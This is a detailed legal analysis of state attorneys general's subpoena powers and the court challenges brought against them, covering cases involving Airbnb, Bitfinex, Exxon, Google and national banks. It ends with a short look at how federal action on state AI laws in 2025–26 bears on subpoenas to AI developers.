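Fifteen years later, the same court was much more accommodating to a state attorney general. Robert Abrams was investigating the beer industry, where brewers had given each wholesaler an exclusive territory and the wholesalers had agreed not to sell outside it. Beginning in May 1985, he sent subpoenas and interrogatories to four brewers, several wholesalers and a trade association. They argued that "seven decades of unanimous precedent" had made such agreements legal in New York and that he therefore had nothing to investigate. An intermediate appeals court agreed.

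In *Anheuser-Busch v. Abrams* (1988), the Court of Appeals reversed. Chief Judge Sol Wachtler wrote that a judge should quash a subpoena only if it is obvious that it will uncover nothing legitimate, or if the information is "utterly irrelevant to any proper inquiry". Judges presume that the attorney general is acting in good faith, and the office needs to show only a reasonable relation between the documents and the investigation. The brewers could have won only if the legality of their agreements had been "free from doubt". Wachtler found that the precedents had approved particular agreements in particular circumstances. The legality of other agreements was arguable, so Abrams could investigate. Under this rule, a company cannot defeat a subpoena merely by showing that the state's legal theory is new or contested.

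The *Anheuser-Busch* test is hard for a company to overcome. When Tyson Foods tried to quash a subpoena about meat prices during the pandemic, an appeals court quoted the test and unanimously ruled for the attorney general, in a decision on the New York Courts website. But *Anheuser-Busch* did not remove the need for a factual basis. The brewers did not dispute, for the purposes of that case, that the agreements existed, so Abrams's evidence was not at issue. An appeals court later quoted both tests in *Matter of Abbruzzese v New York Temporary State Commn. on Lobbying*, published by New York Courts. Other judges have required a factual basis for the attorney general's subpoenas, so the rule is not limited to city agencies.

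California's courts, following *Brovelli*, liken the attorney general's investigative power to a grand jury's and require little more than a short description of the investigation. New York's Court of Appeals has found a "fundamental distinction" between a grand jury's subpoena and one issued by an official, because no judge directly supervises the official. A later decision, available on the legal research site Midpage, concluded from this that the official must "come forward" with facts that establish relevance once the recipient objects.

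New York's requirement probably changes how an attorney general prepares more often than it changes the outcome. An attorney general can usually meet it by reading a batch of complaints or spending a few hours reviewing a company's website.

### Airbnb's hosts

On October 7, 2013, according to The Habitat Group, Attorney General Eric Schneiderman subpoenaed Airbnb for the names and addresses of thousands of its users. He suspected hosts, who rent out their homes through the site, of breaking housing and tax laws. Airbnb was involved mainly as the holder of their records. According to CBS New York's *Judge Blocks State AG's Subpoena About Airbnb Sublets*, the subpoena covered nearly 16,000 hosts over three years.

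The subpoena, which cited section 63(12), demanded a spreadsheet of every host who rented out accommodation in New York State. For each host, Schneiderman wanted contact details, the property address, the dates and price of each stay, payment account information and total revenue. Airbnb had to make the spreadsheet sortable by revenue, presumably so that investigators could start with the biggest operators. Schneiderman also asked for any communications about tax between Airbnb and the hosts.

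Airbnb asked a court in Albany to quash the subpoena, calling it a fishing expedition. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two digital rights groups, filed friend-of-the-court briefs, as did the Internet Association, a trade group. Schneiderman asked the court to order compliance.

The attorney general needed little research to gather a factual basis for the subpoena. State law reserved most apartments for people who stayed at least 30 days in a row, and investigator Vanessa Ip had found more than 1,000 listings when she searched Airbnb for entire homes in New York City for five nights in December. The office also had city data suggesting that few individuals had registered to pay the hotel tax, and an article in which an Airbnb co-founder put the average New York City host's earnings at $21,000 a year. In *Airbnb, Inc. v Schneiderman* (2014), Justice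 Gerald Connolly found this evidence sufficient. He reasoned that a substantial number of hosts might be breaking the law, so the investigation was not a fishing expedition.

He quashed the subpoena anyway, after comparing the list of hosts it covered with the laws they might have broken:

- The housing law applied automatically only in cities of at least 325,000 people, though smaller places could adopt it. The subpoena covered the whole state.
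- The law concerned stays of less than 30 days. The subpoena covered stays of any length.
- The city's hotel tax exempted people who rented out rooms fewer than three times a year, or for no more than 14 days in total. The subpoena included them.
- State sales tax applied to buildings "regularly" used for lodging. The subpoena included a host who had used Airbnb once.

Connolly concluded that the subpoena, as drafted, sought irrelevant material and had to be quashed. This was generous to Airbnb, because much of the list was plainly relevant and section 2304 would have let him strike out the rest. His opinion does not discuss that option. The decision is a trial court ruling, so it does not bind other judges. Its practical lesson for a recipient is to check whether the request covers people or transactions that could not have violated the laws the attorney general cites.

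Airbnb's other arguments failed. It argued that complying would be too burdensome, but Connolly noted that it had not submitted a sworn statement from anyone at the company explaining why. Its claim that the housing and tax laws were unconstitutionally vague was not ripe, because Schneiderman had not yet enforced them against any host. The confidentiality argument failed because Airbnb's own privacy policy allowed it to disclose whatever it believed necessary to answer a subpoena. A company that wants to resist a subpoena on its users' behalf would have a stronger argument if its policy promised them more confidentiality.

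Schneiderman's spokesman, Matt Mittenthal, told Skift, a travel news site, that Airbnb had won only on "a narrow technical issue". The office issued a narrower subpoena the next day, May 14, and announced an agreement with Airbnb a week later. As Huddleston reported in *New York Attorney General, Airbnb reach settlement over user records subpoena* (2014), the company would hand over its data without names, email addresses or phone numbers, and replace user names and apartment numbers with codes. For a year, the attorney general could ask for the identity of any host the office decided to investigate. Airbnb also agreed to show a notice about the housing and tax rules to people listing new properties in New York.

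The office used its right to names. Airbnb later turned over information on 124 current and past hosts, according to Tam and Smythe in *Airbnb Turns Over Data on Top New York City Hosts*. Schneiderman had originally demanded details on more than 100 times as many. Negotiation protected the other hosts, since Connolly had rejected the claim that hosts' details were confidential. The two sides said they had been working on an agreement for six months, so the talks had run alongside the litigation. The ruling may have improved Airbnb's terms, but the attorney general still got the data he needed to find the busiest hosts.

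### Bitfinex and Tether

The attorney general's office had a clearer win against a group of cryptocurrency companies with no headquarters. iFinex ran Bitfinex, a trading platform. Its sister company, Tether, issued a digital currency, also called tether, and told customers that it held one U.S. dollar for each unit. In November 2018, the office began investigating whether the companies had enough cash to pay customers who wanted their dollars back. It sent subpoenas to third parties under the Martin Act and section 63(12). When the companies' lawyers heard about the subpoenas, they agreed to accept subpoenas by email and produced some of the records.

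The investigators then learned that a foreign firm that processed payments for Bitfinex had been refusing since mid-2018 to return close to $1 billion in company and customer money, which the companies had not disclosed. The companies had also left out that Tether had transferred $625 million to iFinex in November 2018 and that iFinex was arranging to borrow up to $900 million more from Tether's reserves. The office warned of a possible conflict of interest, but the companies closed the deal before telling the office they were doing so.

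James's office responded with a Martin Act power that goes well beyond an ordinary subpoena. Under section 354, the attorney general can ask a judge, without notice to the other side, to order the production of documents, sworn testimony and a halt to certain conduct while the investigation continues. On April 24, 2019, a Manhattan judge ordered the companies to produce documents, stop drawing on Tether's dollar reserves and preserve their records. In May he eased the restrictions but refused to cancel the order. Five days later, the companies asked him to dismiss the whole matter for lack of jurisdiction, and he refused.

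An appeals court unanimously upheld his refusal to dismiss in *Matter of James v iFinex Inc* (2020). Justice Ellen Gesmer wrote that there was nothing to dismiss, because no lawsuit existed. A company under a section 354 order can ask the judge to change or cancel it, but otherwise the courts have no role until the attorney general sues. Gesmer still considered the companies' argument that the Martin Act did not apply because tether was neither a security nor a commodity. She wrote that the act's definition of a commodity, which includes "any other good, article, or material", was broad enough to cover it.

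The companies mainly argued that they had too little to do with New York. All were incorporated abroad, and they said they had barred New York customers. But some New Yorkers had continued trading, one executive had lived and worked in the state until at least early 2018, and the companies had used New York banks. Gesmer found these contacts sufficient and added that an investigation requires "a far lighter showing" than a lawsuit. She relied on a 1961 Court of Appeals decision, which held that a subpoena to a foreign company is not improper merely because it may produce the evidence that the company does business in New York. The attorney general needs a reasonable basis for suspecting a violation of New York law, but with that basis can use the investigation to find out whether the office will be able to sue.

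The companies also objected that the office had served an uncertified copy of the order on their lawyers by hand, email and overnight delivery. A mistake in service had defeated the California subpoena to Rocklite, but Gesmer called the missing certification a technicality. The judge had authorized service on the lawyers, who had been dealing with the office for months and had accepted its earlier subpoenas by email. In any case, the companies had waived the objection by leaving it out of their first motion.

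## Exxon against the attorneys general of Massachusetts and New York

Exxon Mobil, like the Bitfinex companies, argued that it had too little connection to a state that was investigating it. It also made the more serious accusation that the attorneys general of Massachusetts and New York were investigating it to punish its views on climate change. Exxon pursued these arguments in state and federal courts from 2016 to 2022, and no judge ruled in its favour on either. Its one clear victory came at a trial over whether it had deceived investors.

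### Forty years of records

In 2015, journalists published internal documents suggesting that Exxon had known long before the public that fossil fuels were warming the climate, but had tried to cast doubt on the evidence. That November, Eric Schneiderman, the New York attorney general who had pursued Airbnb, subpoenaed the company under section 63(12), the consumer protection law and the Martin Act. He demanded its climate research and internal discussions since 1977, its advertising on the subject, and its communications with other oil and gas interests since 2005.

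Maura Healey, the attorney general of Massachusetts, served Exxon with a civil investigative demand (CID) on April 19, 2016. She was investigating whether the company had broken chapter 93A, the state's consumer protection law, by misleading people who bought its fuel or its shares. The CID sought material dating back to January 1976. It listed specific documents, including a 1982 review of the greenhouse effect by Exxon's researchers, and covered every public statement on climate change that Rex Tillerson, then the chief executive, had made since 2012.

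Three weeks before Healey served the CID, she and Schneiderman had appeared with other attorneys general and former Vice President Al Gore at a press conference in New York, under the banner "AGs United for Clean Power". Both talked about investigating Exxon, and the company later built its case around those remarks.

Exxon at first cooperated with New York, producing 1.4 million pages by November 2016, but it challenged Massachusetts in court. On June 15, 2016, it sued Healey in federal court in Texas, its home state. The next day it asked a Massachusetts court to set aside the CID and remove her from the investigation. It also asked that court to wait until the Texas court had ruled. Exxon also sued Claude Walker, the attorney general of the U.S. Virgin Islands, in a Texas state court, and that case ended after he withdrew his subpoena.

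### The inquiry into Healey's motives

Healey asked the Texas judge, Ed Kinkeade, to dismiss the case. She argued, among other things, that he should abstain because the Massachusetts case was already under way. Federal judges make an exception to abstention when state officials have acted in bad faith, and in October 2016 Kinkeade ordered both sides to exchange evidence on whether that exception applied, although Exxon had not asked him to.

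Kinkeade gave his reasons in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Exxon Mobil Corporation v. Healey* (2016). Shortly before the press conference, the attorneys general had allegedly met behind closed doors with a climate activist and with Matthew Pawa, a lawyer known for suing over global warming. Pawa later asked Schneiderman's office what to say if a *Wall Street Journal* reporter asked whether he had attended, and the office told him not to confirm it. Kinkeade also cited Healey's speech, in which she described a "troubling disconnect" between what Exxon knew and what it had told the public. He wondered whether she had decided, before her investigation began, what it would find.

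In November Kinkeade ordered Healey to travel to Texas and testify. Her lawyers complained in *Attorney General Healey's Reply in Support of Her Motion to Vacate Discovery* (2016) that his orders had "predictably ignited resource-intensive disputes". In another filing, her office argued that he had no jurisdiction over her. In December he suspended the discovery and asked for arguments on jurisdiction. By then Exxon had added Schneiderman to the suit.

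In March 2017 Kinkeade transferred the case to federal court in Manhattan, which neither side had proposed. According to a lawyer writing on JD Supra, one sentence in the 12-page order explained the transfer, on the grounds that much of what Exxon complained about had happened at the New York press conference. Most of the rest explained why Kinkeade saw merit in the complaint. According to Inside Climate News' *In Setback for Exxon, Texas Judge Kicks Climate Change Case to New York*, he wrote that Exxon's claims raised "important issues that should be determined by a court", but that a different court should decide them.

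### Why the bad-faith claim failed

In *Exxon Mobil Corporation v. Healey*, the new judge, Valerie Caproni, found the same evidence much less persuasive and dismissed the suit on March 29, 2018. Exxon had made seven claims, mainly that the investigations violated the First Amendment by discriminating against its viewpoint, that the demands were unreasonable searches under the Fourth Amendment, and that biased prosecutors had denied it due process. It also alleged a conspiracy and an abuse of legal process.

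Caproni found that all of these claims depended on improper motive, even the search claim. *Morton Salt* had left little room to object to an investigation merely because it was a fishing expedition, so Exxon argued that the searches were unreasonable because they had no legitimate purpose. At this stage, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they make the claim plausible. In Caproni's view, Exxon therefore had to allege facts suggesting that the attorneys general knew their investigations lacked merit and went ahead for other reasons.

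Judge Caproni read the whole transcript of the press conference and accused Exxon of cherry-picking from it. Schneiderman had called climate change a settled question and blamed "confusion" on people who profited from it. He had also said that his office was "not prejudging anything" about Exxon and that it was too early to know what it would find. Healey had mentioned Exxon once and said that certain companies "may not have told the whole story". Caproni thought these remarks suggested that both officials suspected fraud, which is the proper reason to investigate. An attorney general can believe both that climate change is real and that a company lied about it. She asked whether a maker of opioid painkillers could block an investigation because a prosecutor had said that the public deserved accurate information about opioids.

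Exxon's evidence about activists helped its case only if the activists had acted in bad faith and the attorneys general shared their purpose, and Caproni accepted neither inference. Exxon described a 2012 meeting in La Jolla, California, where Pawa and others discussed litigation as a way to obtain its internal documents. At a January 2016 meeting in the offices of the Rockefeller Family Fund, activists considered which legal options were best for "getting discovery" and "creating scandal". These were Exxon's most damaging quotations, but it did not allege that Schneiderman or Healey had attended either meeting. The quotations also did not show that the activists thought Exxon was innocent, since people who believe a company committed fraud also want its documents. Even if the activists had acted in bad faith, Exxon had no facts showing that the attorneys general shared their purpose. Caproni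 called the advice to Pawa about the reporter "interesting" but did not think it changed anything.

Exxon also cited the demands themselves as evidence of malice. They covered papers from the 1970s, although the New York statutes allowed suits over at most the previous six years. Caproni replied that old research could show what Exxon knew when it made more recent statements. She also noted that Exxon had not challenged the relevance of these requests before the New York judge supervising its compliance. Exxon should have raised the objection there too, because that court could narrow the requests.

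Finally, Exxon objected to a change in Schneiderman's theory. By late 2016 his office was asking about "stranded assets", oil and gas reserves that future climate rules might make too expensive to extract and that Exxon might therefore have overvalued. Exxon called this an investigation in search of a crime, but Caproni considered it normal for an investigator's theory to change as documents come in. Exxon also argued that federal securities rules on reporting reserves displaced state law, but she found nothing in those rules that stopped a state from asking for the records.

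The decision is persuasive on the individual pieces of evidence, but it leaves little room for mixed motives. An official may sincerely suspect fraud and still choose a target, or press harder, because of the target's politics. Evidence of that would mostly be in the official's emails, which a company cannot get if the judge dismisses the case before discovery. Exxon argued on appeal that Caproni had demanded evidence too early and drawn inferences in the states' favour, but the appeals court decided the case on other grounds. Exxon's defeat did not rule out retaliation claims, and Media Matters, a media watchdog, later succeeded with one against another attorney general.

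### How Massachusetts reached a Texas company

While the federal case moved from Texas to New York, the Massachusetts courts dealt with the CID. Judge Heidi Brieger ordered Exxon to comply in January 2017. Exxon appealed, and two weeks after Caproni's decision the state's highest court unanimously affirmed the order. Justice Elspeth Cypher's opinion in *Exxon Mobil Corporation v. Attorney General* (2018) mostly addressed personal jurisdiction, a court's power over a particular person or company.

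A state's courts have power over a company in any dispute if it is incorporated or headquartered there. Exxon was incorporated in New Jersey and run from Texas, so Massachusetts needed a connection between what Exxon did in the state and the matter before the court. Exxon said there was none, because it engaged in no "suit-related conduct" in Massachusetts. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported Exxon, arguing that recent U.S. Supreme Court decisions required a "substantial connection" between the claims in a lawsuit and the company's activities in the state, and that Brieger had never looked for one.

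Cypher pointed out that no lawsuit existed yet. During an investigation, she wrote, a court should compare the company's activities in the state with the investigation's main subjects, whether or not investigators have found any wrongdoing. She then went through two tests. The first came from the state's long-arm statute, which lists the situations in which Massachusetts courts can have jurisdiction over out-of-state parties, including claims "arising from" business they transacted in the state.

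The more than 300 Exxon and Mobil service stations in Massachusetts easily counted as business. Exxon licensed its brands to a local company under a fifteen-year contract, for a monthly fee based partly on the stations' fuel sales. It was harder to show that the CID arose from the stations. Exxon argued that the franchisees did their own advertising, and one of its managers swore to it. But the contract gave Exxon the right to approve, "in its sole discretion, all forms of advertising" for the stations. The court had held in an earlier case that a franchisor was responsible for a franchisee's conduct if the franchisor controlled, or had the right to control, the practice that caused the harm. Cypher applied the same test and concluded that Exxon was communicating with Massachusetts consumers through the stations.

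Healey still had to connect advertisements at filling stations with climate research from the 1970s. Exxon argued that its franchisees had nothing to do with climate change. Cypher relied on the breadth of chapter 93A, under which an advertisement can be literally true and still deceive people by omitting something important. Healey had to learn what Exxon knew to find out whether it had omitted something, so the research files were connected to the stations, wherever Exxon kept them.

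The second test was constitutional due process, which requires that a company has deliberately done business in the state, that the matter relates to that business, and that using the court's power would be fair. Besides the stations, Exxon had made print and radio advertisements specifically for Massachusetts, and its website directed drivers to their nearest station. Cypher added that chapter 93A also protects businesses. The company that signed the fifteen-year contract had agreed to cover Exxon's losses from certain consumer and environmental claims, so it had an interest in any risk that climate change posed to Exxon's business. On fairness, Exxon had offered no evidence that responding would be unreasonable.

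Exxon's best precedent was a 2017 decision in which the U.S. Supreme Court stopped California's courts from hearing claims by people from other states against the drug maker Bristol-Myers Squibb, because those claims had no link to anything the company did in California. Cypher distinguished the case because Healey was acting on behalf of Massachusetts residents over possible violations in the state.

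Several rules follow for a company that receives a demand from a state where it is not based:

- The state needs a link between the company's activities there and the subject of the investigation. A large volume of unrelated business is not enough.
- Business conducted through local partners counts if the company has the right to control the conduct under investigation, even if it seldom uses that right.
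- Once the link exists, the demand can cover records that the company created and keeps elsewhere.
- A company that considers the demand unfair has to produce evidence of the unfairness.

Only the constitutional part of this analysis applies outside Massachusetts, because other states have their own long-arm statutes. But courts elsewhere have also accepted fairly modest links. In New York, a resident executive and some bank accounts helped to establish jurisdiction over Bitfinex's owners, and in California the plastics association's main link to the state was a lobbyist. Cypher's reasoning about omissions goes furthest. She cited no station advertisement that mentioned the climate, because on her theory leaving it out might be deceptive. Under that reasoning, any company that advertises a product in a state could have to disclose there what it privately knows about the product's dangers.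 A company with no customers, staff or marketing in the state would have a much better objection.

### Relevance, burden and bias

In Massachusetts, the recipient of a CID bears a "heavy burden" of showing good cause to set it aside. The court asks whether the demand describes the documents with reasonable particularity, whether they are "plainly irrelevant", and whether the quantity is excessive. These are close to *Morton Salt*'s conditions, though it is harder to prove that documents are plainly irrelevant than to question whether they are reasonably relevant.

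Cypher thought the demand was specific enough because it concentrated on what Exxon knew about the effects of fossil fuel emissions. Exxon argued that papers from 1976 were irrelevant because chapter 93A has a four-year time limit for lawsuits. She found no support for this "either in law" or "logic". The limit restricts which deceptions the state can sue over, but an old memo can still show what the company knew when it made a recent statement.

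A demand is excessive in Massachusetts only if it seriously interferes with the company's operations, for example by tying up too many staff or removing records it needs. Exxon had already given Schneiderman 1.4 million pages in response to a similar subpoena from New York, so Brieger inferred that complying again would not be too hard. Cypher accepted the inference and added that a demand is allowed to impose considerable expense if only the recipient has the information. A company that complies with one state's demand will therefore probably find it harder to argue that the next state's demand is too burdensome, unless it can show how the requests differ.

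Exxon made its accusation of bias in two forms, one of which was that the CID was a pretext and therefore arbitrary. Cypher replied that the statute requires the attorney general only to believe that a violation has occurred or is occurring. Healey did not need probable cause or confidence that she would find anything. The published documents gave her grounds for concern.

Exxon also asked the court to disqualify Healey's whole office over the press conference, citing a professional rule against prejudicial public statements about an investigation. Brieger had found that Healey was explaining the basis of her investigation to the public, and Cypher saw no reason to overrule her. An elected official can reasonably tell voters what she is investigating. This standard tolerates strong language, but Healey had also qualified her claims with "may" and "it appears". An attorney general who announced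 a company's guilt, or threatened it over its opinions, would give a judge stronger grounds for disqualification.

### The preclusion trap

The Massachusetts case also helped end the federal one. Caproni found Exxon's claims ripe only because judges in both states had by then ordered it to comply, which exposed it to contempt if it refused. But the Massachusetts order was also a final judgment, and she held that it barred Exxon's claims against Healey.

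Exxon appealed, and in *Exxon Mobil v. Healey* (2022), Judge Richard Sullivan of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed with Caproni about preclusion. Federal courts must give a state judgment the same effect that the state's own courts would. In Massachusetts, a judgment prevents the same parties from litigating the same claim again, even with arguments that the losing side could have made but did not. Exxon's Massachusetts petition and its federal complaint both alleged that the CID punished its speech, and both described the same press conference and activists. Exxon had also told the state court that the two cases sought "the same relief".

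In a footnote, Brieger had declined to address Exxon's free speech arguments "at this time", because the law does not protect deceptive advertising and Healey was still investigating whether Exxon's advertising had been deceptive. Exxon reasonably argued that Brieger could not have decided a question she had put off. Sullivan read the footnote together with the rest of Brieger's decision, in which she had considered the charge of viewpoint discrimination and found that Healey had sufficient grounds to act. He concluded that Brieger could not have enforced the CID without rejecting the constitutional objections.

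Exxon also complained that a hearing on a CID is too limited to settle a civil rights claim. Caproni had partly agreed. She refused to treat Brieger's individual findings as binding under issue preclusion, which stops a party from reopening a particular question that a court has decided, because the state court had made Exxon carry a heavier burden than it would in federal court. Claim preclusion, which bars the whole claim, has no exception for a heavier burden. A company can therefore lose its federal claim through a state proceeding whose findings would not have been reliable enough to bind it on any single point.

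The solicitor general later called this a "Catch-22", because a federal suit filed before the state judge's order was unripe, and the order could preclude one filed after it. Caproni acknowledged that the result might seem harsh, but blamed Exxon's "strategic decision to litigate on multiple fronts". She wrote that state courts can hear federal constitutional claims and that nobody has a right to have a federal judge decide them. Exxon could have put its whole case to the Massachusetts court and asked for discovery there.

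That is good advice for recipients, but it doesn't remove the trap. Had Exxon stayed out of the Massachusetts courts, Healey could have asked them to enforce the CID. Sullivan wrote that preclusion applies equally to a party on the defensive, so a judgment in her case would probably have had the same effect. The only federal court that could then have reviewed it was the U.S. Supreme Court, which chooses its cases and declined Exxon's in January 2019. In 2026 the Court eased the first half of the trap in the case about donors' identities.

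Preclusion depends on state law, and Caproni found no earlier Massachusetts decision on whether an order enforcing a CID has this effect. It is also uncertain whether such an order limits a company's defences when the state later sues it. Healey sued Exxon under chapter 93A in October 2019, and she told the judge in that case about the 2022 ruling after it was issued. Exxon's law firm, Paul, Weiss (2022), responded that losing a dispute over a CID should not stop a company from raising constitutional defences in a later suit by the state. If it does, a hurried motion to quash could weaken a recipient's defence years later.

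Sullivan held that Exxon's claims against New York were moot because the state had closed its investigation. A challenge to a subpoena can normally continue after the investigation ends, because a court can still order the state to return the documents. But Exxon had already signed an agreement under which New York would return or destroy the confidential ones. Exxon asked the court to at least vacate Caproni's ruling, since no appeals court would now review it. Sullivan refused, partly because Exxon had helped end the investigation. It had stopped agreeing to extend the state's deadline to sue, which forced the attorney general to file a case, and had then pushed for an early trial.

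### New York's loss at trial

Schneiderman's first subpoena focused on what Exxon had known about climate science since the 1970s, but the lawsuit New York later filed alleged that Exxon had deceived investors about the risk that climate regulation posed to its business. By then the company had produced millions of pages and dozens of witnesses.

Justice Barry Ostrager heard the case without a jury in a twelve-day trial. He had also supervised Exxon's compliance with the subpoenas, for which the attorney general had needed only to show that the documents were reasonably related to a legitimate investigation. To win the lawsuit, the office had to prove that Exxon had more likely than not made material false or incomplete statements that would have misled a reasonable investor.

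On December 10, 2019, Justice Barry Ostrager ruled that the New York attorney general's office had not proved any of its claims against Exxon. More than three years of investigation and pre-trial discovery had produced too little evidence. The office had told Ostrager that it would call investors whom Exxon had misled, but none testified that Exxon had deceived them. Letitia James, who had become attorney general that year, did not appeal. The ruling does not mean that Exxon was right about the attorneys general's motives, or that the subpoenas were improper, since investigators request documents before they know what the documents will prove.

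## Google against Mississippi's attorney general, and subjects reserved to federal law

When Mississippi subpoenaed Google in 2014, the company argued mainly that federal law put much of the subject outside the state's authority, whereas Exxon attacked the motives of the officials investigating it. A federal trial court blocked the subpoena, but an appeals court threw out that order because Google had sued too early, and did not decide whether Google was right. The U.S. Supreme Court had already accepted a similar objection in a dispute over mortgage lending because Congress had restricted who may inspect a national bank, but Congress has passed no such restriction for AI developers.

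### Seventy-nine pages

Jim Hood, Mississippi's attorney general, spent almost two years complaining to Google before he subpoenaed it. He thought the company did too little about pirated material, counterfeit goods and illegal drug sales accessible through its search engine and YouTube. The Fifth Circuit's appellate decision in *Google, Incorporated v. James M. Hood, III* (2016) recounts his demands. In 2013 he asked for a "24-hour link" that attorneys general could use to have pages removed from search results within hours. He also wanted Google to promote "authorized" sites and remove whole sites that existed mainly to infringe copyright.

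Google made some concessions. It set up a system for Hood's office to flag videos for prompt review. After being trained on the system, the office flagged seven videos, and Google removed six of them. Google also blocked some Autocomplete search suggestions and stopped allowing advertisements on videos about health and pharmacies.

In October 2014 Hood issued the subpoena under Mississippi's consumer protection law. It was 79 pages long, with 69 interrogatories and 141 document requests, and gave Google thirty days to respond. It defined "dangerous" content to include anything that could "directly, indirectly or tangentially" encourage activity that could lead to physical harm, which would seem to cover a skateboarding video. One request sought every document about any action Google had considered, taken or not taken to remove videos promoting dangerous or illegal content. The request had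 no time limit, and Google had removed or blocked more than 180 million videos for policy violations in 2014 alone.

The two sides agreed to move the deadline to January 2015, and Google handed over about 100,000 pages. On December 17 Hood's office refused to shorten the period or drop the subjects that Google considered reserved to federal law. Google sued in federal court two days later, without first asking a state court for help.

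### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act protects internet companies from liability for publishing content that other people created. Google said the documents it had produced showed that third parties had created everything Hood objected to. Hood's office had anticipated this argument and used the subpoena to ask about Google's acts whether or not section 230 protected them.

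Hood replied that he was investigating Google's "own conduct". Google's software generated the Autocomplete suggestions and ranked the search results, and the company made money from YouTube videos that he said involved illegal activity.

His reply suggests a weakness in using section 230 to object to a subpoena. The immunity concerns liability, and an investigator may need a company's records to find out who created the content. In *Oklahoma Press*, the Supreme Court let a federal official demand records to learn whether the wage law covered a publisher at all. Hood could have made the same argument about immunity. Google had a better objection to any request that concerned only conduct for which no state could hold it liable, because the answers could not help prove a violation.

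Section 230 would probably help an AI developer less than it helped Google, because a chatbot composes its answers and the developer would find it harder to argue that somebody else created them. Records of how the developer tested its model concern the developer's own conduct, regardless of who created the answers.

Google also argued that the investigation violated its First Amendment rights and those of its users. Hood's letters gave this claim some support, because he had told Google which websites to promote, demote or remove, and had threatened legal action if it did not cooperate. Google also made a Fourth Amendment claim, and argued that federal law preempted the parts of the investigation that concerned copyright or imported prescription drugs.

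The trial court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while a case continues. It barred Hood from enforcing the subpoena and from bringing any civil or criminal case against Google for making other people's content accessible. Techdirt's *Appeals Court Says Google Must Take Further Abuse From AG Jim Hood* (2016), which openly took Google's side, reported that the trial court thought section 230 blocked many of Hood's actions.

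### Why the injunction came too early

Judge Stephen Higginson, who later wrote the Spirit AeroSystems decision, vacated the injunction for a unanimous panel. He first rejected two of Hood's arguments for keeping the case out of federal court. Google could sue there because it alleged that a state official was violating its federal rights. Hood had not asked a state court to enforce the subpoena, so there was no state case to interfere with and the trial court did not have to abstain.

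Google lost because its challenge was not ripe. The subpoena was non-self-executing, so Google faced "no current consequence for resisting the subpoena" until Hood asked a state court to enforce it, and it could raise all its objections if he did. The Fifth Circuit already treated federal agencies' subpoenas this way, and Higginson saw no reason to give a state's subpoena less respect. Spirit got further before the same judge because the Texas statute, read literally, punished a refusal before any review.

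Higginson also found no basis for barring future lawsuits. A federal court can stop a state from suing only if the suit is imminent, and Hood's complaints ranged from piracy to human trafficking. It was unclear which of them he would pursue, or whether the case would concern only content that other people had created. Google still had to show an imminent injury, even though it had raised a free speech claim.

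The Fifth Circuit left most of the dispute undecided:

- It expressed no opinion on whether the subpoena was reasonable, despite its breadth.
- It did not decide whether section 230 would protect Google if Hood sued. Higginson called the immunity broad and cited courts that had dismissed claims against Google because of it, but he also cited courts that had refused to do so at an early stage.
- It did not decide whether federal law kept Mississippi from investigating copyright infringement or drug imports.
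- It left open whether Google could seek a declaration, as opposed to an injunction, about future enforcement.

Twitter later met the same obstacle when it sued Texas attorney general Ken Paxton, but in 2026 the Supreme Court made it easier for some subpoena recipients to sue early.

### National banks: lawsuits but no subpoenas

In 2005 Eliot Spitzer, then New York's attorney general, found in public mortgage data that certain banks charged Black and Hispanic borrowers different interest rates from white borrowers. He asked several national banks for non-public information about their lending, relying on section 63(12), the statute his successors used against Airbnb and Exxon. Wells Fargo, Citigroup and others refused.

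The federal government charters national banks, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal agency, supervises them. The National Bank Act protects them from "visitorial powers" except where federal law or the courts allow it. Visitorial powers are the old right to inspect chartered corporations that Justice Rutledge mentioned in *Oklahoma Press*. The Comptroller had issued a regulation that barred states from demanding national banks' records or suing the banks to enforce state law. The Comptroller's office and a banking association won court orders that stopped New York from doing either.

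The case reached the Supreme Court as *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association*, after Andrew Cuomo had succeeded Spitzer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cuomo v. The Clearing House Association, L.L.C* (2011), the justices ruled five to four in June 2009 that New York could sue the banks. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that overseeing a corporation's affairs is different from enforcing the law against it, and that a state law the state may not enforce would have a "bark" without a "bite". But the Court upheld the ban on subpoenas, with all nine justices agreeing that federal law prevented New York from using one to get these records.

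A state suing a bank has to file a complaint and follow the rules of discovery under a judge's supervision. Subpoenas would have given the attorney general much easier access to the bank's books, which would have made the role closer to the Comptroller's.

An attorney general therefore has to sue a national bank before compelling it to hand over its records. That works only if outside evidence can support a complaint. Spitzer had such evidence because federal law requires lenders to publish mortgage data. An attorney general investigating a problem that shows up only in internal files may never learn enough to sue, even though the state has the right to. Howe made this point in *Opinion Recap*, published on SCOTUSblog the day after the ruling. Her firm had filed a brief supporting New York's side.

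Attorneys general later complained of this problem. Morgan Lewis' *US State Attorneys General Seek Use of Federal Cudgel Against Banks* (2023) describes letters in which 20 of them asked federal regulators to make national banks cooperate, saying the banks had "effectively stonewalled" their investigations. Some banks have a reason to answer voluntarily, because a refusal can prompt a public lawsuit with discovery.

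Congress wrote the *Cuomo* rule into Title 12 of the U.S. Code (*Banks and Banking*) in 2010. The provision preserves an attorney general's authority "to bring an action against a national bank" and does not mention subpoenas. A 2009 Senate draft would also have protected court actions to make a bank produce records for an investigation, but the enacted provision omits that language.

Section 230 might produce the opposite result. A state could perhaps demand records to find out who created some content, and then be unable to sue because a third party created it. The Fifth Circuit did not decide that question. A company that relies on federal law therefore has to show that the law bars the state from investigating, since showing that the state could not win a lawsuit may not be enough.

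### State AI laws in late 2026

As of late November 2026, no federal move against state AI laws had limited an attorney general's power to subpoena an AI developer. Older federal laws such as section 230 can still apply.

President Donald Trump began the current effort on December 11, 2025, with Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It directs the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. States on that list would lose access to some federal broadband money. The order does not mention subpoenas, but its closest provision tells the Commerce Department to identify laws that may unconstitutionally force developers to "disclose or report information". Officials might apply that description to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE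 Act, which require frontier developers to disclose safety information.

An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself. The Supremacy Clause puts the Constitution, federal laws and treaties above state law, and an order to federal officials is none of these. Those officials can ask a court to find that an existing federal law displaces a state one, or issue regulations under authority that Congress has given them. Trump also directed his advisers to draft legislation that would preempt state AI laws, which would be unnecessary if the order already did so.

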